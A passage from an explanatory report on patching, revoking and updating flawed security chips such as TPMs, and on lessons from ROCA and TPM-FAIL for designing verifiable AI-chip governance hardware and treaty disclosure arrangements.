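Infineon wrote corrected TPM firmware but could not send it directly to most owners. According to Infineon's *TPM update*, the makers of computers and operating systems had to distribute it. Microsoft made the flaw public on 10 October 2017, but some owners of Fujitsu laptops had to wait until December or February for an update, according to Fujitsu's *Infineon TPM Vulnerability*.

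The repair also had to happen in a particular order, which Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) sets out:

1. Install the Windows update, which detects a vulnerable TPM and has Windows generate new keys in software instead.
2. Find out which machines are affected.
3. Install the PC maker's firmware update.
4. Set up new keys for each service that relied on the old ones.
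5. Clear the TPM, after making sure that this won't lock away any data.

An owner who installed the new firmware first could no longer tell whether the machine had been affected, or whether its existing keys were weak. The update did not strengthen those keys, so Microsoft's detection script compared the current firmware version with the version in use when the owner last cleared the TPM. If the two differed, the script displayed an instruction to clear the TPM again.

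Microsoft also warned that companies might be unable to trust some reports from its device attestation service. The problem arose if somebody had tampered with the device and the company's server checked only the attestation key's certificate. Microsoft advised these companies to have the server check the endorsement key's certificate instead and to update the TPM.

A regulator who sees an approved firmware version in a quote would therefore still need to know which firmware generated the attestation key that signed it. An AI chip should replace its attestation keys during a security update, and the certificate for each new key should name the firmware that generated it.

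Estonia's cards were easier to repair than most PCs. They contained other cryptographic code besides the flawed RSA library, so they could switch to elliptic-curve keys. Their holders could also update them from any computer with a card reader. According to the Estonian company Cybernetica, engineers chose this solution quickly because they had few alternatives. Most of the time went into the cards' software, the remote update system and the many services that had to accept the new keys.

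When the researchers published a summary of their findings, the Estonian police saw no reason to suspend or revoke the cards' certificates, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. Estonia later suspended them, while other countries revoked theirs. Suspension prevented anyone from using an unsafe card but let its holder renew it without much trouble.

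Documents that people had already signed remained valid. Each legally binding signature had a time stamp, which could show that the holder had signed before information about the flaw was available. The same method could keep an AI chip's earlier reports valid, but it assumes that nobody found the flaw before the researchers did. That assumption is riskier when a state has a reason to look for flaws and keep them secret.

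### How long makers take

Vendors differ considerably in how quickly they respond to a reported flaw, as shown by the disclosure records for TPM-FAIL and for the 2026 attack that reset a firmware TPM's count of wrong PINs to an earlier value.

| Company | First told | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (TPM-FAIL) | 1 February 2019 | Released a firmware update on 12 November 2019 | 284 days |
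| STMicroelectronics (TPM-FAIL) | 15 May 2019 | Revised chip passed the researchers' test on 12 September 2019 | 120 days |
| Winbond (restored PIN count) | January 2025 | Considering a new version of its flash chip, no commitment | 22 months by November 2026 |
| AMD (restored PIN count) | February 2026 | Reviewing the report, no commitment | 9 months by November 2026 |
| Microsoft (restored PIN count) | April 2026 | Agreed to recommend longer PINs | 7 months by November 2026 |

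Intel's nine months ended with the public release of its fix, whereas STMicroelectronics' much shorter time ended when it showed the researchers a working chip, so the two are not directly comparable. Moghimi and colleagues do not report when STMicroelectronics' customers received one. Intel told the researchers within 11 days that an outdated cryptographic library was involved, so diagnosis took up very little of the nine months.

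The 2026 flaws are harder to fix because they involve several companies. Winbond would have to change its hardware to stop a voltage drop from exposing the flash chip's key. Werling and colleagues think AMD could fix its part of the problem with firmware, and they sent it two possible fixes. Microsoft, which depends on both companies, classified the attack on its login PIN as moderate in severity. It agreed to raise the recommended minimum PIN length from four digits to six, which lengthens the worst-case search from 40 hours to 168 days.

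A longer PIN helps protect a laptop from a thief, but no similar measure stops an AI chip's owner from restoring a used licence, because the owner doesn't have to guess anything. A government that relies on such a chip should therefore write a repair deadline into the contract or the law before it needs one. The deadline should bind the company that sells the complete product, which can then set its own requirements for a flash supplier.

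### Patching a certified chip

An owner can remove the flaw only by installing a security fix, which replaces the certified version that the laboratory evaluated.

Common Criteria addresses this through a procedure called assurance continuity. The maker describes the change in an impact analysis report. If the change counts as minor, the product can receive a maintenance update without a full re-evaluation. The public sees a short maintenance report but not the maker's analysis.

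Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which at least one flaw had been found since certification. One maker had left a vulnerable feature in place and revised the manual to make sure users kept it switched off. Another took until three years after certification to fix three flaws that had all been public before the product was certified. Several makers argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated boundary and gave their reasons only in the confidential analysis. The researchers recommend publishing these analyses, with a list of every flaw considered. They also want certification agencies to explain why a certificate has ended early.

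The number of changed lines is a poor guide to whether a change is minor. A correction to how a library chooses primes might be short, but the security of every RSA key the library later generates depends on it. A regulator of AI chips also has to consider that a maker might hide a back door in an urgent patch.

If a regulator allows a grace period for urgent updates, perhaps of 90 days, a laboratory can use that time to examine how the update differs from the certified version. The patch may contain a new flaw, but delaying it would leave chips exposed to one that attackers already know about. A separate security block would shorten the examination, because most patches wouldn't change that block.

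### Revoking a chip's identity

Clearing a TPM does not help if a flaw has exposed its endorsement key. The maker can add that key to a list of keys that verifiers should reject. This works well for one stolen key, but after a flaw like ROCA the list might have to include the key of every chip from several years of production, nearly all of them used by people who have done nothing wrong.

The maker then has to give the genuine chips new identities, which is the difficult part. If an attacker may have a copy of the old endorsement key, the maker can't tell whether a request signed with it came from the chip or from the attacker's computer. Somebody could inspect each chip in person, but that would be slow with hardware in thousands of data centres across many countries.

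A designer can prepare for a flaw by giving each chip a second endorsement key that stays unused until the first one fails. The two keys need different algorithms, separate code and separate secrets, or one flaw could expose both. The maker should also use a different certifying key for each model and production period, so that it can revoke a stolen key without disabling every chip it has sold.

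Mass revocation also makes smuggling harder to detect. Suppose a regulator revokes the keys of 100,000 chips, and 500 of them have been smuggled. Before the revocation, those 500 might have stood out because they didn't answer location checks. Afterwards, none of the 100,000 can give a reliable answer, and only one in 200 of them is smuggled. The regulator would have good reason to leave weak keys in force for a while, especially if each one is expensive to break. Suspending the chips in batches, as their replacements become ready, would keep the number of unverified chips manageable.

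### When an algorithm gets too old

A weakness in an algorithm affects every maker that uses it, unlike a flaw such as ROCA, which affects one company's implementation. SHA-1 was built into TPM 1.2, so owners could stop relying on it only by replacing the chip. The algorithm labels in TPM 2.0 have since let the Trusted Computing Group add post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

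The labels make the standard easier to revise, but a chip already in use may lack the memory or speed for a new algorithm. A signature from ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a typical ECDSA signature. A designer who leaves room only for today's signatures could repeat the mistake of TPM 1.1b, whose 256-byte structures had no space for longer hashes.

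This problem became more urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They did not name the affected algorithms, so a chip designer cannot tell from the statement whether existing attestation keys are at risk.

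The replacements are also in some doubt. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had just published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard, ML-KEM. Anthropic found no practical way to break either standard but said it was somewhat less confident in their long-term security.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) responded on 2 December by urging operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't patch. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and the whole federal government must now finish the switch to these algorithms by 2030 instead of 2035. The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA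 urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

NIST uses the term "crypto agility" for the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running. Estonia had already seen the need for this after the ROCA flaw. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a recommendation that the country choose its next identity cards with replacing algorithms in mind.

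On an AI chip, a flaw is most dangerous in the algorithm that checks firmware updates, because that algorithm is usually in permanent code. If an attacker learns to forge the signatures it checks, the chip will accept the attacker's firmware. The maker can't safely fix this with another update, because the chip can't distinguish the maker's updates from the attacker's. The permanent code should require two signatures based on different mathematics, such as one from ML-DSA and one that relies only on a hash function, so that an attacker would have to forge both. Hash-based signatures can be large and slow, but this hardly matters for a chip that checks one only when it starts or receives new firmware.

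### Updates that an owner can't refuse

PC owners can ignore a TPM update for years. CNAS proposed a security module that would block an AI chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date, which would force users to install fixes. However, the chip can't detect on its own that a newer version exists, and its owner could block notice of the update by disconnecting the chip from the internet. An operating licence could solve this by stating the oldest firmware version it permits. When the current licence runs out, the chip would need new firmware to use the next one.

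The chip also has to reject old firmware, which still has the maker's valid signature. Otherwise an owner could reinstall a version with a known flaw and use the flaw to extract the chip's keys. Werling and colleagues make this point about any fix from AMD and suggest using electronic fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore. If each serious security fix blows one fuse, a chip with three blown fuses can refuse any firmware that predates the third fix. The chip has a limited number of fuses, so the maker should save them for serious security fixes.

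DICE gives further protection because new firmware automatically gets new keys that the old firmware can't calculate. A verifier can then reject the vulnerable version's keys. None of this helps if the attacker has extracted the underlying device secret, as researchers did with AMD's processors, because that secret is enough to calculate the keys for every later version.

Forced updates create risks of their own. A faulty update could stop thousands of chips at once, so the maker should test each update on a small number first and give data centres a few weeks to schedule the work. Whoever signs updates can also change what the chip reports or enforces, so the signing key is as powerful as the licensing key.

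If only the maker signs firmware updates, it can release a fix quickly, but a rival government has to trust that the fix contains nothing else. If several states must sign, a state that has found a way to exploit the flaw could block the fix. Splitting the firmware would reduce this conflict between speed and trust. The maker alone could sign updates to the ordinary firmware, while updates to the governance block would need, say, three signatures out of five. The maker would publish the source code of each change, so that a state that refused to sign would have to give a reason others could check.

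### An agreement with an open flaw

Security researchers usually tell the maker first, wait for a fix and then publish, so that customers can protect themselves. This order doesn't suit a governance chip, because the customers are also the potential attackers. Publishing the details of a flaw in an operation counter would show every owner how to cheat. It would be better to withhold the technical details until nearly all the chips have the fix, even if the maker has to announce that an urgent update is coming.

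A treaty between rivals complicates disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. If an American chipmaker reported a flaw to the US government in chips that verified a treaty with China, the United States could exploit the flaw before China knew about it. If the company told both governments at once, both could exploit it. The treaty might instead send such reports to a joint technical body, which would immediately start extra checks on both sides without giving either government the details.

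Until the flaw is fixed, other checks would have to replace the chips' reports. Intel took 284 days to release a fix for TPM-FAIL, which is long enough to complete a large training run. The parties could agree in advance that an unfixed flaw triggers more frequent inspections, seals on the affected servers and access to records of electricity use. These measures are more intrusive than a signed report, so both sides would want the flaw fixed quickly. They would also need to keep enough inspectors available to avoid being left without a fallback. Estonia had this problem when it found that most of its services had no acceptable alternative to the card.
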